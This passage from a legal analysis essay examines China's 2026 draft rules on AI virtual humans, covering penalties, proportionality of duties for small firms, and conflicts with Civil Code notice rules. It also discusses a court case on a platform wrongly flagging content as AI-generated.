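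In July 2026, the CAC published a draft revision of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services that includes a blacklist. It would restrict serious violators or ban them from providing internet information services, which could make it harder for them to start again. In *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), CCTV News quotes Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who says this would address offenders that keep switching to new companies. The revision is also still a draft, but as a State Council regulation it would rank above the Draft Measures.

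Another proposal, the CAC's draft Anti-Cyberviolence Law (*中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）*, 2026), would require platforms to recheck the identity of suspicious accounts, trace AI-generated abuse and report it. The draft covers concentrated or persistent attacks on rights such as the rights to reputation and portrait. It could apply to a group that posts large numbers of sexual fakes of Gao online, but probably not to a merchant who uses her face to sell knee supports.

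Large companies have more reason to worry about Article 66. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for breaking data laws including the PIPL, and fined two of its executives 1 million yuan each. That case involved an enormous amount of data and no cloned faces, so a cosmetics brand should not expect a similar penalty. But a marketing manager might personally have to pay 100,000 yuan, which is a good reason to check that there is a consent form.

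The fine under Article 24 adds little to what the PIPL already allows, but a service suspension could hurt a large company. Losing a sales avatar during the November shopping festival might cost a brand far more than a 200,000 yuan fine.

None of these fines goes to Gao. If the merchant cannot pay both a fine and her damages, Article 187 of the Civil Code requires the merchant to pay her damages first.

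### Whether the duties are proportionate

Ma criticises the draft as "one-size-fits-all". Large platforms already have automated checks and teams of reviewers, but the same requirements could be a serious burden for a small company. Ma would prefer something closer to the EU's Digital Services Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Ma also thinks the draft gives providers, technical supporters and users duties that are too similar.

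Chen Bing, by contrast, argues that the draft's main strength is that it divides responsibility precisely among technical supporters, providers, users and platforms, so that they cannot blame each other. Between providers and users, Chen says, whoever actually controls the virtual human bears final responsibility.

The criticism about firm size is slightly overstated. Article 15, by Huang's account, requires technical capacity and staff "suited to the scale of operations", and Ma's own summary includes the same qualification. An avatar app with four employees would not need as many reviewers as Douyin. But it would still need logs, emergency procedures, a complaints channel and agreements with its suppliers and customers, and the draft sets no threshold below which these duties become lighter. The company would have to guess how much monitoring was enough, and a regulator could disagree after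 something went wrong.

On the same day as the Draft Measures, the CAC published draft rules to simplify data protection duties for small processors of personal information. Han Kun's list of new rules for April 2026 includes both drafts. The rules for small processors might reduce a small avatar company's paperwork under the PIPL, but they would not obviously reduce its duty to monitor virtual humans, so Ma's suggestion of tiers is still worth adopting.

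Chen is right that the draft names different roles, and it gives them some different work. For example, only providers would have to sign the service agreements. But providers and users would both do much of the daily work, so their duties are more shared than precisely divided. 段 and colleagues also read the draft as giving this work to both. Sharing duties prevents a merchant from blaming the app, which is valuable, but it may also make two companies do the same monitoring.

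The principle about control would be a sensible way to divide the blame afterwards. If the merchant wrote Gao's lines and chose the product, the merchant should bear more responsibility than the app. The principle is less helpful as a rule for daily work, because the merchant controls only what the clone says and the app controls only whether the clone exists.

Yu Xun, a law professor quoted by 中国之声, gives a better reason for including users. Responsibility for complex technology used to rest mainly with a few large platforms, but now almost anyone can create and publish a virtual human. The merchant who decided to copy Gao needed only an app and some of her videos. A rule that bound only AI companies would not cover that merchant.

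Chen and Ma disagree less than they first appear to. Chen also recommends clearer lists of responsibilities and penalties, and regulation by risk, with licences and full audits for uses such as medical diagnosis and lighter supervision for entertainment and basic customer service. Chen would not need to recommend these changes if the draft already divided everything precisely.

Ma's other concern is that the draft may conflict with the Civil Code's notice rule. The Code lets the accused user answer, and the platform may then have to restore the content. The draft would require a provider to suspend the service immediately in serious cases and deregister the virtual human. Suppose an actor has licensed a digital copy to a brand, and the actor's former agency falsely reports it as a fake. If the app deregisters the copy within an hour, the brand's answer the next morning may arrive too late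 to prevent this.

The conflict in that example is real but should be rare. Article 1197 of the Code already requires a platform to act without a notice when it knows about an infringement. The draft's duty also applies only when the provider discovers illegal activity, and an unsupported accusation does not meet that condition. An app can usually comply with both rules by suspending the figure first and deregistering it only after the other side has had a chance to reply. The CAC could remove most of the doubt by writing that sequence into the final text.

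Ma's warning that the draft could expand liability indirectly is more convincing. If an app failed to monitor its avatars as the Measures require, a claimant could argue that it should have known about the infringement. That risk would give apps a strong incentive to remove anything doubtful.

Platforms also take a legal risk when they remove too much. In another Beijing Internet Court case, a platform hid a user's answer of about two hundred characters and banned the user, Tang, from posting for a day because it decided the answer was AI-generated and unlabelled. Its human reviewers had looked for obvious signs of human emotion, which the judges did not consider a scientific test. The platform also could not adequately explain its algorithm's decision, so the judges held that it had broken its contract with Tang and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the record of the violation.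 An app that deregistered a licensed avatar on similar evidence could expect the brand to sue for much more.
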